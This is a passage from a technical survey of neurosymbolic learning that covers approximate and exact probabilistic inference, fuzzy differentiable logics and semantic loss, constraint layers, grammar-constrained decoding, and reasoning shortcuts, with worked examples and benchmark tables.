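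Digit addition shows a different effect. Suppose an untrained network gives every digit probability 0.1 and the label is 5. Six proofs are equally likely, from 0 + 5 to 5 + 0. The derivative of DeepProbLog's loss with respect to a digit's score is the digit's probability minus its share of the successful proofs. For the first image, this is 0.1 − 1/6 ≈ −0.07 for each digit from 0 to 5, and +0.1 for each digit from 6 to 9. The training step raises the scores of the six possible digits and lowers those of the four impossible ones, which is all that the label justifies. If the solver keeps only the proof 0 + 5, the derivative for the first image is −0.9 for 0 and +0.1 for every other digit. The step then sharply raises the score of 0 and lowers the scores of 1 to 5, even though those digits fit the label equally well.

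Even so, Li and colleagues make a single proof the default and report that it works best for many applications. In their PacMan-Maze task, a program receives an image of a 5 × 5 maze and must reach a goal while avoiding enemies. A network recognises what is in each cell, and the rules find a safe path. After 50 training games, this system succeeded in 99.4% of tests, whereas a network trained to choose moves directly from the image reached 84.9% after 50,000 games. As with digit addition, the first system had the advantage of being given the rules, but its result shows that a single proof can provide enough signal for training.

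The lost probability matters more when a program contains "not". Without negation, dropping proofs can only make the answer too low, but with negation it can also make the answer too high. Suppose the door program has two independent indications that a person is suspended, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2. The exact probability of a suspension is 0.44, so the probability that the person is in good standing is 0.56. If the solver keeps only the likelier proof and then negates it, it gets 0.70 instead. A door that opens above 0.6 would then let the person in, although the exact answer would keep it shut.

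Sinha and colleagues rate Scallop as faster than DeepProbLog because it can stop at the best k results and use database optimisations. On digit addition, which system is faster depends on the size of the numbers. Maene and colleagues timed one pass through the training data on a CPU, with Scallop keeping three proofs. For single digits, Scallop took 52 seconds and DeepProbLog took 242. For two-digit numbers, Scallop took 601 seconds and DeepProbLog took 323. An approximation can evidently be slower than exact inference when its bookkeeping for each fact takes a lot of computation.

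### Sampling

Another way to avoid the full count is to draw worlds at random according to the network's probabilities and record how often the query holds. This works badly at the start of training. If an untrained network gives all digits the same probability, at most one in 10,000 random readings of two four-digit numbers adds up to the sum on the label, so almost every sample is useless.

It is better to sample only from worlds that agree with the label, in proportion to their probability. Computing the gradient for "image 1 is a 3", for example, requires the share of these worlds in which the first image is a 3. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* proposes an estimator, WeightME, that uses such samples, and shows that a constant number of them is enough for strong guarantees on the estimated gradient. But obtaining the samples is hard for complicated formulas, so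 practitioners use approximate samplers. The paper leaves open how the errors of these samplers affect the guarantees.

The same paper proves that estimating the gradient is intractable in general but becomes tractable during training. This may be because worlds that agree with the label are no longer rare once the network gives the right answer a reasonable probability.

The form of the formula matters too. Since 1989, a fast method has existed for estimating the probability that at least one of a list of alternative proofs holds, to within any chosen percentage and with any chosen degree of confidence. No comparable method exists for a list of constraints that must all hold. Even with alternative proofs, the length of the list can be a problem.

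### Training a network to do the counting

A-NeSI replaces the count with a second neural network that predicts the sum from the digit probabilities. Producing its training data takes almost no compute. The system generates a set of digit probabilities, samples digits from them, adds the digits with an ordinary program, and trains the second network to predict the result. The network that reads the images then learns from gradients that pass through the second network.

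To keep the second network small, van Krieken and colleagues had it predict the sum one digit at a time. Two 15-digit numbers have about 2 × 10¹⁵ possible sums, but 152 outputs are enough to represent every sum this way. The system learned to add 15-digit numbers from 2,000 labelled sums. Exact inference with the plain program would have to check about 10¹⁵ combinations per query.

The drawback is a biased gradient, since any error in the second network passes into the training of the first. Someone also has to choose how to split up the output and what made-up probabilities to train on. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) describes the need for a prior over these probabilities as a significant limitation of A-NeSI and says the method still needs testing on more common counting problems.

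However, the approximation need not affect the finished system. After training, one can run the exact addition program on the most likely reading of each image. For the tasks in the paper, this is never worse than using the second network's prediction. If the second network makes the prediction instead, A-NeSI can add a symbolic check that gives probability zero to any choice that cannot lead to a valid answer.

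### Circuits on graphics processors

A graphics processor (GPU) is fast when it can apply one operation to many numbers at once. Neural networks suit it well, but an arithmetic circuit is an irregular graph in which most nodes have only a few connections. Earlier researchers had concluded that such circuits were too sparse to run efficiently on GPUs.

KLay sorts the nodes into layers so that each layer depends only on the one below, and merges duplicate nodes. For each layer it stores two lists of positions, one to read from and one to write to. In the alarm circuit, the bottom layer holds b, 1 − b and e. The next layer reads positions 1, 2 and 3, writes to positions 1, 2 and 2, and multiplies values written to the same position, which gives b and (1 − b)·e. The top layer adds the two. Standard machine learning software has fast versions of these operations.

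One benchmark is to find a low-weight path across a 12 × 12 map from the computer game Warcraft, using a circuit of over a million nodes. For a batch of 128 examples, Maene and colleagues found that evaluating the circuit and its gradient node by node took 11.5 seconds on a CPU and 18.9 seconds on a GPU. KLay took 1.6 milliseconds on a GPU, less than the neural network itself. KLay gives the same answer, but it doesn't reduce the work of compilation, and the circuit still has to fit in memory.

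*Lobster* (Biberstein, Li and colleagues, 2025) speeds up Scallop programs without requiring changes to them. It translates Datalog's database operations into simple instructions that a GPU can run on whole columns of facts. Across eight tasks, Lobster was on average 5.3 times as fast as Scallop. Training was 1.2 to 16 times as fast, with small gains where the neural network already took up most of the time. On Pathfinder, where the task is to decide whether dashed lines connect two dots in an image, training time fell from 41 hours to 32. To fit the GPU, Lobster keeps only one proof per fact and needs a limit on proof length set in advance, which was 300 facts in the tests. On the two tasks that needed probabilities but no gradients, program analysis and predicting how RNA molecules fold, exact inference with ProbLog exceeded a two-hour limit in all but one case.

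DeepLog, whose circuits run on KLay, stays exact. Derkinderen and colleagues compared it with the original DeepProbLog on the plain digit addition program. The DeepLog software description by Manhaeve and colleagues from 2026 reprints the results, in seconds per query:

| Digits per number | DeepProbLog, CPU | DeepLog, CPU | DeepLog, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.14 × 10⁻³ | 1.09 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.62 × 10⁻⁷ |
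| 2 | 3.52 × 10⁻² | 4.13 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.52 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1.32 × 10⁻¹ | 2.43 × 10⁻³ | 1.52 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4 | – | 1.96 × 10⁻¹ | 5.40 × 10⁻² |

DeepLog is much faster at every size, but its time per query on the GPU rises by a factor of 100 from two digits to three and about 355 from three to four. The GPU is 27 times faster than the CPU at two digits, but less than 4 times faster at four. If a fifth digit multiplied the time by 355 again, one query would take about 19 seconds, and one pass through 6,000 training sums would take 32 hours. These factors only roughly measure how the circuit grows, because the batch size was chosen separately for each entry. The times also exclude compilation, so they understate how long a new program takes.

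### Which tasks are practical

Three standard tests show how far exact circuits and A-NeSI reach:

| Task | Exact circuits | A-NeSI |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a Sudoku given as images | 4 × 4 | 9 × 9 |
| Finding a cheap path on a map | 12 × 12 | 30 × 30 |
| Adding handwritten numbers | 4 digits, or 10 with carries | 15 digits |

With a single proof per fact, Lobster also handles handwritten formulas, family relations that take up to ten steps to infer from a text, mazes of 20 × 20 cells and RNA sequences of up to 175 bases. Casper's very long sums and Rader and Russo's playing-card arithmetic are among the larger tests from 2026. DeepLog still lists sampling as future work.

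The number of objects alone is a poor predictor of whether exact inference is feasible. A door system for 1,000 employees is easy if the personnel records are certain and only the camera image is uncertain, because the solver considers just 1,000 possible identities for one face. If a network instead had to judge from video which of the 1,000 people know each other, there would be about half a million uncertain facts, one for each pair. Computing the exact probability that two of these people are linked through some chain of acquaintances would then be infeasible.

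## Logical rules as a training loss or an output layer

Exact inference takes a lot of computation, largely because the solver must avoid counting a possible world twice. Fuzzy logic avoids this counting by giving every statement a degree of truth from 0 (false) to 1 (true) and computing the degree of a compound formula directly from the degrees of its parts. This takes little computation, however many facts the formula links. If the operations have useful gradients, the resulting function can serve as a training loss. A translation of formulas into such functions is called a differentiable logic.

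The formula usually supplies a second term in the loss, next to the ordinary one, as in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026):

L = L_pred + λ · L_logic

L_pred measures how far the outputs are from the labels, L_logic measures how far they are from satisfying the rule, and λ sets the rule's weight. L_logic needs no labels, so a rule can provide a training signal on unlabelled data.

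### From a formula to a loss

In an example from van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, a network describes an image with two objects, and the rule is that every part of a chair is a cushion or an armrest. One common translation uses products:

- a and b: ab
- a or b: a + b − ab
- not a: 1 − a
- if a then b: 1 − a + ab

The network gives 0.9 to the first object being a chair, 0.95 to the second being part of it, 0.5 to the second being a cushion and 0.1 to the second being an armrest. The premise is true to degree 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, the conclusion to degree 0.55, and the rule to degree 1 − 0.855 + 0.855 × 0.55 ≈ 0.615. The rule is almost fully true for the other three pairings of the objects, and multiplying the values for all four pairings gives 0.612.

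The largest derivative, 0.77, is for "the second object is a cushion", so a training step mostly raises the network's rating of that statement. A person would also conclude that the second object is a cushion. The step raises "armrest" less (0.43) and lowers "chair" (−0.43) and "part of" (−0.40). The second-largest derivative in magnitude, −0.50, is for the statement that the first object is part of itself. The network already rates that statement at 0.001, so there is almost nothing left to correct.

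### Three versions of "and"

The product is only one way to translate "and". The main alternatives are named after the logicians Kurt Gödel and Jan Łukasiewicz. Each gradient in the table gives the derivative with respect to a, then b.

| | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | min(a, b) | ab | max(a + b − 1, 0) |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.8 |
| Gradient at a = 0.3, b = 0.9 | 1, 0 | 0.9, 0.3 | 1, 1 |
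| Gradient at a = 0.3, b = 0.6 | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.3 | 0, 0 |

Gödel's version corrects only the weaker statement, even when the other is almost as weak. Łukasiewicz's corrects both at full strength, but its gradient is zero when a and b add up to less than 1. The network therefore learns nothing from the rule when it is most clearly violated. The product nearly always has a gradient, but it is small if both statements are weak. If a and b are both 0.1, for example, both derivatives are 0.1. Taking the logarithm helps, since the derivative of log(ab) with respect to a is 1/a, which grows as a shrinks.

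The row for 0.9 and 0.9 shows a more basic defect. In ordinary logic, "A and A" means the same as "A". Under the product, stating A twice lowers its truth from 0.9 to 0.81, and stating it ten times lowers it to 0.35. Under Łukasiewicz's version, ten repetitions give 0. Logically equivalent rules can therefore produce different networks, and a rule accidentally included twice gets extra weight. Only Gödel's version avoids this, but it has the sparsest gradient.

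### Rules about many objects

Most useful rules begin with "for all". A fuzzy system evaluates such a rule for each object in a batch and combines the results. Suppose four objects satisfy the rule to degrees 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2.

| "For all" as | Value | Derivative for each 0.9 | Derivative for the 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| minimum | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| average | 0.725 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 minus the root-mean-square shortfall from 1 | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.49 |
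| sum of logarithms | −1.93 | 1.1 | 5 |

The minimum gives a gradient only to the worst case, which is a mistake if that case is a real exception. If the rule is that ravens are black and one raven is painted red, training keeps pushing the network to misdescribe that bird. The plain average treats all four objects alike. The last two options give more weight to bad cases without ignoring the rest, and van Krieken and colleagues found that both work well. Łukasiewicz's "and", extended to n objects, has a nonzero gradient on only 1/n! of all possible inputs, or about one in 3.6 million for ten objects.

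Logic Tensor Networks, which Luciano Serafini and Artur d'Avila Garcez introduced in 2016, is the best-known framework of this kind. It represents objects as lists of numbers and predicates as networks that turn these lists into degrees of truth. The user chooses the fuzzy operators, and training maximises the truth of all the formulas together. *sLTN* (Rinaldi and Serafini, 2026) lists applications in image interpretation, recommendation and medicine, and extends the language to rules about order, such as "if the drawing of a digit is complete in one video frame, it is complete in the next".

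### DL2 and semantic loss

Engineers often need rules about quantities. DL2, short for "Deep Learning with Differentiable Logics", measures how badly a comparison fails. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, give its definition, in which 0 means true and larger numbers mean worse violations:

- a ≤ b: max(a − b, 0)
- A and B: the sum of their losses
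- A or B: the product of their losses

If a controller must keep a room between 18 and 22 degrees and lets it reach 25, the DL2 loss is 0 + 3 = 3. The gradient stays the same however hot the room gets, which is an advantage over Łukasiewicz's version. But stating the upper limit twice doubles the loss to 6. The loss also depends on the units, so missing a humidity limit by 30 percentage points would count ten times as much as the temperature error. DL2 has no general "not", so negation has to be applied to the individual comparisons, with "not a ≤ b" becoming "b < a".

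Semantic loss, proposed by Jingyi Xu and co-workers in 2018, is the probabilistic alternative. It treats the network's outputs p₁, …, pₙ as probabilities of independent facts and takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula α is true:

L(α, p) = −log Σ_{x ⊨ α} ∏_{xᵢ true} pᵢ · ∏_{xᵢ false} (1 − pᵢ)

The sum runs over all truth assignments x that satisfy α, so it is the weighted model count from exact inference. For example, a rule might require that exactly one of three labels applies. If the outputs are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the three permitted assignments have probabilities 0.378, 0.108 and 0.028. These add up to 0.514, so the loss is about 0.67. A training step raises the first output and lowers the other two.

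Logically equivalent formulas always have the same semantic loss. If A has probability 0.9, so does "A and A". "A or not A" always has probability 1, whereas the product translation gives it only 0.75 when A is at 0.5. However, computing the semantic loss requires weighted model counting, which can be slow.

### Satisfying a rule by never triggering it

An implication is true whenever its premise is false. A network can thus satisfy "if p then q" without ever asserting q, a result known as vacuous satisfaction. Under the product translation, the truth of the rule and its derivatives are

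I = 1 − p + pq, ∂I/∂p = −(1 − q), ∂I/∂q = p

With the premise at p = 0.5 and the conclusion at q = 0.1, the gradient lowers the premise with strength 0.9 and raises the conclusion with strength only 0.5. If training could move p and q freely, following the gradient would keep (1 − q)² − p² constant, here at 0.56. The premise would reach 0 when the conclusion had risen only to 0.25, making the rule fully true. In general, the premise falls to 0 if p + q starts below 1, and the conclusion rises to 1 if p + q starts above 1.

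Semantic loss has the same problem. If p and q are independent, 1 − p + pq is the exact probability of the implication, so training on its logarithm follows the same path. Łukasiewicz's implication, min(1 − p + q, 1), lowers p and raises q at the same rate. Starting from p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, they would meet at 0.3, where the rule counts as fully true.

Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, measured the effect with handwritten digits. They removed the label from every 6 and instead supplied the rule that if an image turned upside down is a 9, the original is a 6. The unlabelled training images were all sixes, so the premise was always true. The violation rates below follow from the rates they report for the two halves of the rule on test images of sixes.

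| System | Rule violated | Sixes recognised | Accuracy on all digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network without the rule | 67.0% | 0.0% | 88.4% |
| Semantic loss | 0.0% | 0.0% | 76.1% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | at most 0.4% | 7.8% | 60.5% |
| NeurASP | 1.2% | 0.0% | 87.6% |
| DeepProbLog | 6.3% | 0.0% | 87.2% |
| Takemura and Inoue's method | at most 7.7% | 92.3% | 96.7% |
| DeepStochLog | at most 2.3% | 97.7% | 97.0% |

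The network trained with semantic loss learned never to call an upside-down 6 a 9. It complied perfectly and would have ranked first on violations alone, but it did not recognise a single 6. Its accuracy on all digits also fell, probably in part because an upside-down 6 looks like a real 9.

DeepProbLog and NeurASP use exact inference and also failed, so fuzzy degrees of truth cannot be the whole cause. Takemura and Inoue credit their own result to a matrix encoding that links each network output to one logical atom and pushes it towards 0 or 1. But NeurASP also has such a link, and they accept that the link alone is not enough. DeepStochLog, which attaches probabilities to the rules of a grammar, did best on this test. The matrix method recognised 65.6% of nines in the reverse experiment and 42.4% of sixes in another digit dataset, so it is only a partial remedy. An earlier training method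 that Zenan Li and co-workers designed in 2022 to prevent such shortcuts recognised no sixes here.

Blocking the gradient to a rule's premise, so that training can only raise the conclusion, can make a network less accurate than training it without rules. Van Krieken and colleagues trained a network with labels for 1% of the images and rules such as "if x is a zero and y shows the same digit, y is a zero". That premise is false for most pairs of images. An implication that blocked the gradient to the premise gave 90.5% accuracy, compared with 95.2% without any rules. With product operators, 92% of the gradient fell on the premises, about 99% of it correctly, and accuracy was 96.5%.

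The two experiments are consistent because they differ in how often the premise is true. Lowering the premise's truth value was nearly always right for random pairs of digits and always wrong for the upside-down sixes. The formula doesn't specify which case applies, so the person who writes it has to supply that information another way, for example by adding a rule that forces the premise to be true somewhere. In Rinaldi and Serafini's video example, a network could satisfy "once complete, always complete" by never classifying a drawing as complete, so they also require the last frame to be complete.

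### Which operators work best

The ranking of the operators changes from test to test. When Takemura and Inoue trained a digit network on sums, the product reached 91.7%, Łukasiewicz's "and" 87.5% and Gödel's 82.9%. In one of the mixed configurations that van Krieken and colleagues tried, Łukasiewicz's version reached 97.0% and the product only 20.3%. Their best result, 98.0%, came from a mixture of operators that no longer obeyed the usual laws of logic. An existing method without rules had already achieved 98.9% with 100 labelled images, far fewer than they used.

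The weight λ complicates comparisons further. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) found that with a badly chosen weight, operators expected to perform poorly could beat those expected to perform best. Published rankings of differentiable logics therefore depend partly on how well each one was tuned.

### Checking the logics in Coq

Since experiments do not settle which logic to use, some researchers have turned to proofs. In *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2024) encoded six logics in Coq (now called Rocq), a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical argument. They used the common syntax from *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (2023), so that one formula could have six interpretations. Two of the team, Bruni and Komendantskaya, had taken part in the PADL panel.

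They looked at several properties. An "and" is idempotent if "A and A" equals "A", and associative if the grouping of conditions doesn't matter. A logic is sound if any formula that scores exactly "true" is true and any formula that scores exactly "false" is false. Shadow-lifting means, roughly, that improving any one condition while the others stay the same improves the whole conjunction.

| Logic | Idempotent | Associative | Sound | Shadow-lifting |
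|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Łukasiewicz | no | yes | no | no |
| Product | no | yes | yes | yes |
| DL2 | no | yes | without negation | yes |
| STL | yes | no | without negation | yes |

STL comes from a logic for signals that change over time. Its "and" is roughly a weighted average in which the worst condition counts most. The sixth logic, Yager's, has the same entries as Łukasiewicz's.

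Unsoundness can make a false formula count as completely true. In this encoding, the false comparison 3 ≤ 1 has a fuzzy truth of 1 − (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. Łukasiewicz's "or" adds truth values, capped at 1, so "3 ≤ 1 or 3 ≤ 1" has a truth of 1. A network could therefore reach zero loss on this formula while violating both halves.

No row has "yes" in every column, and none ever will. Varnai and Dimarogonas, who designed STL's "and", proved that shadow-lifting, idempotence and associativity cannot all hold. A short argument shows why, for an operation f that always rises when either input rises. If f is associative and idempotent, then

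f(a, f(a, b)) = f(f(a, a), b) = f(a, b)

Because f rises with its second input, equal results require equal inputs, so f(a, b) = b. The same reasoning for the first input gives f(a, b) = a. Both can be true only if a = b.

A designer therefore has to give something up. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026) builds losses on linear logic, where using a statement twice differs from using it once. This seems more honest than treating the difference as an implementation detail, though programmers have to give up the habit, from ordinary logic, of treating the two as equivalent.

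The formalisation exposed gaps in published proofs of shadow-lifting and provided the first soundness proof for STL. The 2024 version leaves out quantifiers, which most specifications need. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) still describes adding them as unsolved.

### A low loss is no guarantee

Soundness applies only to formulas that score exactly "true", and training rarely reaches that score. An average truth of 0.999 over 1,000 images can mean that one image violates the rule completely. For a rule about all inputs in some region, such as all slightly altered versions of an image, training searches the region for the worst input it can find and adjusts the weights to correct the model's output on it. If the search misses an input that violates the rule, the loss stays low despite the violation.

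The loss may also express a different property from the one the engineer wants to prove. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) reports such mismatches even for simple robustness properties. Vehicle addresses them by translating a single specification into both a loss and a query for a verifier. The loss helps to train a network that may pass the verifier's check, and passing the check guarantees the property.

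### Building the rule into the output

Another family of methods makes violations impossible by building the rule into the network's last layer. For the rule that a suspended person stays out, the layer can cap the score for "enter" at 1 minus the score for "suspended". If the network outputs 0.8 for "suspended" and 0.9 for "enter", the cap lowers the "enter" score to 0.2. If both labels use a threshold of 0.5, they can never both apply. CCN+ builds layers of this general kind from rules in propositional logic. These layers take little compute to run, but the designer has to decide which score the layer changes.

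A semantic probabilistic layer works with whole combinations of labels. It removes the forbidden ones and rescales the rest:

P(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(y) / Z(x)

Here q is the distribution the network has learned, c(y) is 1 if the combination y obeys the rule and 0 otherwise, and Z(x) is the total probability of the permitted combinations. Suppose "suspended" has probability 0.3 and "enter" has probability 0.8, independently. The forbidden combination has probability 0.24, so Z = 0.76. After rescaling, "enter" falls only from 0.8 to 0.74, while "suspended" falls from 0.3 to 0.08.

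The layer has enforced the rule mainly by lowering the score for "suspended", so the rule is again satisfied vacuously. Every output is consistent with the rule, but a suspended person may still get in. If the personnel records gave the suspension as a certain fact, the same layer would reduce "enter" to 0.

Hard constraints have other drawbacks. Z(x) is a weighted model count, and the layer must compute it for every prediction, whereas a training loss is computed only during training. Training data also can't correct a mistake in a hard rule. If the rule is that all ravens are black, a network trained with a soft penalty can still learn from labelled photographs that white ravens exist, but a network with a hard layer can never predict one.

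The violation rate is zero by construction, so accuracy is more informative. For example, the NeurASP system trained on 15 Sudoku boards enforced every rule but misread 29% of the test boards.

### Grammar-constrained decoding

A similar technique for language models is called grammar-constrained decoding. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. A separate program uses a formal grammar to find the tokens that cannot continue a valid text and sets their probabilities to zero. The resulting text is certain to be well formed unless a length limit cuts it off before it ends.

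Removing forbidden tokens one step at a time can distort the model's probabilities. Suppose the grammar of a door controller permits only two commands, `deny` and `admit ana`. The model starts with `deny` with probability 0.3 and `admit` with probability 0.7, but after `admit` it continues with `everyone` 99% of the time and `ana` 1% of the time. The full command `admit ana` therefore has probability 0.007, compared with 0.3 for `deny`, so among permitted commands `deny` should appear about 98% of the time. Token-by-token decoding instead produces `admit ana` 70% of the time, because it chooses `admit` before the grammar rules out `everyone`, and `ana` is then the only permitted continuation.

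Correcting this requires computing the probability that each possible beginning will lead to a permitted ending, which is again a sum over many possibilities. Even then, a grammar controls only form. If it allowed any employee's name after `admit`, it would accept `admit ben` even though Ben is suspended.

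## When learned symbols do not mean what the rules assume

In the door program, "suspended" has a clear meaning because the personnel department enters the suspensions. When a network learns its symbols only from final answers, as in digit addition, their meaning is less certain, because wrong digits can give the right sums.

A reasoning shortcut occurs when a model gives correct labels and satisfies the rules, but its learned concepts have the wrong meanings. Because the final answers are correct, it is harder to notice than vacuous satisfaction, in which a network obeys an "if-then" rule by never making the "if" part true.

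### Stopping for the wrong reason

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain the problem with a self-driving car. A network reads two concepts from each camera image, "pedestrian" and "red light", and the rule tells the car to stop if either is present. The training data pair each image with the correct action but do not record why it is correct. Now compare the intended network with one that has the two concepts swapped:

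| Scene | Intended reading | Swapped reading | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | neither | neither | go |
| pedestrian only | pedestrian | red light | stop |
| red light only | red light | pedestrian | stop |
| both | both | both | stop |

Both networks choose the right action in every row, so they have the same loss and accuracy. The loss therefore gives gradient descent no basis for favoring either one. More data would not help, since the table already contains every possible scene. A test on new images would not help either, since the swapped network also gets those right.

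The difference appears when the rules change. Suppose an ambulance company reuses the network with a rule that lets the vehicle pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road. When a pedestrian steps out, the swapped network reports a red light and no pedestrian, and the ambulance drives on even though the new rule is sensible and the solver applies it correctly.

The swapped network's explanations are also misleading, because they attribute a stop for a pedestrian to a red light. As Marconato and colleagues point out, a shortcut does no harm to someone who only wants correct actions under the original rule. But it matters to people who want to reuse the concepts, inspect them or prove something about them.

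### Four sums, three readings

A small arithmetic task, MNIST-Half, makes it possible to work out all the shortcuts by hand. It belongs to rsbench, a collection of tasks for studying reasoning shortcuts that Samuele Bortolotti and co-workers published in 2024. The network sees pairs of handwritten digits from 0 to 4, but only in four combinations: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Let φ(d) be the digit the network reads when the image shows d. To get all four sums right, it needs

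φ(0) + φ(0) = 0, φ(0) + φ(1) = 1, φ(2) + φ(3) = 5, φ(2) + φ(4) = 6

The first equation gives φ(0) = 0, and the second then gives φ(1) = 1. The other two equations leave one choice open. If φ(2) = a, then φ(3) = 5 − a and φ(4) = 6 − a. No reading can exceed 4, so a ≤ 4 and 6 − a ≤ 4, which means a is 2, 3 or 4.

| Image shows | a = 2 (intended) | a = 3 | a = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
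| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Sum given for 3 + 4 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

The last row tests a sum that was not in the training data, and only the intended reading gives the correct answer. A network with outputs for all ten digits would allow even more readings, because *a* could then be any integer from 0 to 5.

If the training data also contain every digit added to itself, the network needs φ(d) + φ(d) = 2d for each digit d, so φ(d) = d and all five digits are fixed. The sum 2 + 2 = 4 alone would be enough here, since it forces a = 2. Ordinary digit addition includes all these pairs, which is why it has no shortcuts for a network that reads each image separately.

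### Counting the wrong readings

The same reasoning gives a general way to count shortcuts. Let g be a true combination of concepts, such as "pedestrian, no red light", and let β(g) be the answer that the rules derive from it. Let α be a mapping from true combinations to the combinations that the network reads. Marconato and colleagues count the mappings that give the right answer throughout the training data and subtract one for the intended mapping:

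number of shortcuts = Σ_α 1[ β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data ] − 1

The bracket 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the driving example, the network must map the empty scene to itself, but it can map each of the three "stop" scenes to any of the three "stop" readings. That makes 3³ = 27 mappings, of which 26 are shortcuts. Each set of M combinations that lead to the same answer multiplies the count by M^M, so the count grows very quickly with M.

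The four causes of shortcuts also appear in the formula, and the first is the knowledge, β. If the label for two yes-or-no concepts is 2C₁ + C₂, each combination has its own label, so no shortcut exists. But if the label is "C₁ or C₂", three combinations share a label, as in the driving example.

The second cause is data coverage, which determines how many combinations g the mapping has to get right. If the training data contains only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a network could read the 4 as a 3 and the 5 as a 6 and still get both sums right. If we add 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, the first of these determines the 5, which then determines the 4 and the 3, and the 3 determines the 2.

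The third cause is the class of networks, since α ranges only over mappings that the network can learn. For example, suppose the input is two images of binary digits, and the label is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are equal. A network that processes both images together has 15 shortcuts. If a single network classifies each image separately, the only shortcut left is to classify every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

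The fourth cause is the loss. The condition in the formula covers only the final answers, and adding terms to the loss can rule out some of the mappings that satisfy it.

The number of possible mappings grows so fast that counting them by hand is impractical for most tasks. The rsbench tool countrss translates the conditions into a logical formula and estimates the number of solutions with an approximate model counter. It does not need a trained network, but it assumes that the network will extract each concept separately, because otherwise the formula becomes far too large.

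### When learning provably works

If the count is zero, a system such as DeepProbLog that fits the labels perfectly must have learned the right concepts. This theorem, which Marconato and colleagues take from work by Bortolotti and others, assumes that each input determines its concepts and that the concepts determine the label. It also assumes that a network cannot make an answer more certain by spreading weight across readings that lead to different answers. Probabilistic systems meet this condition, but some fuzzy-logic systems may not.

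In practice, data is finite and the fit is imperfect. For this case, Kaifu Wang, Efthymia Tsamoura and Dan Roth proved a generalisation of the argument about digits added to themselves in 2023. It applies when one network reads k inputs separately and the rule gives a different answer for each concept repeated k times, as addition does with 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on. The error rate on concepts is then at most of the order of the k-th root of the error rate on labels.

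The root comes from the repeated inputs. Suppose a network misreads 10% of 3s as 5s. It then reads about 1% of 3 + 3 pairs as 5 + 5, which gives 10 instead of 6. With other rules, misreading one input might not change the answer, but misreading both this way always does. A label error of 1% is thus compatible with a concept error of around 10%. The number of examples the theorem requires grows roughly as 1/ε^k, where ε is the acceptable concept error and k is the number of inputs. Halving ε takes about four times as many examples with two inputs and sixteen times as many with four.

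If the rule does not meet the condition, the guarantee does not hold. In the binary example, 0 and 0 give the same label as 1 and 1, so a network can get every label right while misreading every digit.

### Asking a solver for a second reading

A developer may only want to know whether a task has any shortcut at all. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, use answer set programming for this. They describe the possible readings, exclude the intended one and ask the solver for another. For MNIST-Half, a version of their program looks like this:

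```
digit(0..4).
1 { reads(D,R) : digit(R) } 1 :- digit(D).
:- reads(0,A), A+A != 0.
:- reads(0,A), reads(1,B), A+B != 1.
:- reads(2,A), reads(3,B), A+B != 5.
:- reads(2,A), reads(4,B), A+B != 6.
:- reads(0,0), reads(1,1), reads(2,2), reads(3,3), reads(4,4).
```

The second line makes the solver choose exactly one reading for each digit. The next four lines discard readings that give a wrong sum, and the last line discards the intended reading. The program has two answer sets, one for each shortcut. If it had no answer sets, the task would have no shortcuts of this type.

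Takemura and colleagues show that looking only for pairs of concepts that can be swapped misses other misreadings that satisfy the rules. Suppose the only rules are that the second digit follows the first and the third follows the second, counting 0, 1, 2 and then 0 again. Swapping the meanings of any two digits breaks these rules, but reading 0, 1, 2 as 1, 2, 0 or as 2, 0, 1 does not.

In the worst case, the check is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution, and counting the shortcuts is #P-complete. In practice, each check took about half a second or less on the eight rsbench tasks, with the search capped at 10,000 readings. Four of the tasks are:

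| Task | Shortcuts if concepts may share a reading | Shortcuts if each reading occurs once |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd (sums of digits) | 35 | 1 |
| CLE4EVR (objects in a scene) | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

The figures for the last two rows are less informative than they look because, for tasks without handwritten digits, the team used two to eight made-up samples to represent the training data. A full dataset would exclude more readings.

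The method can also repair a task by settling the meaning of one concept at a time, which amounts to supplying a label. The digit tasks needed one or two such labels. BDD-OIA needed 21, one for each of its concepts, so the rules contributed nothing. On another driving task with 21 concepts, the repair did not succeed within 100 steps. This is puzzling because each step should settle a concept that was still open, so 21 steps should be enough.

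### Labels and extra tasks

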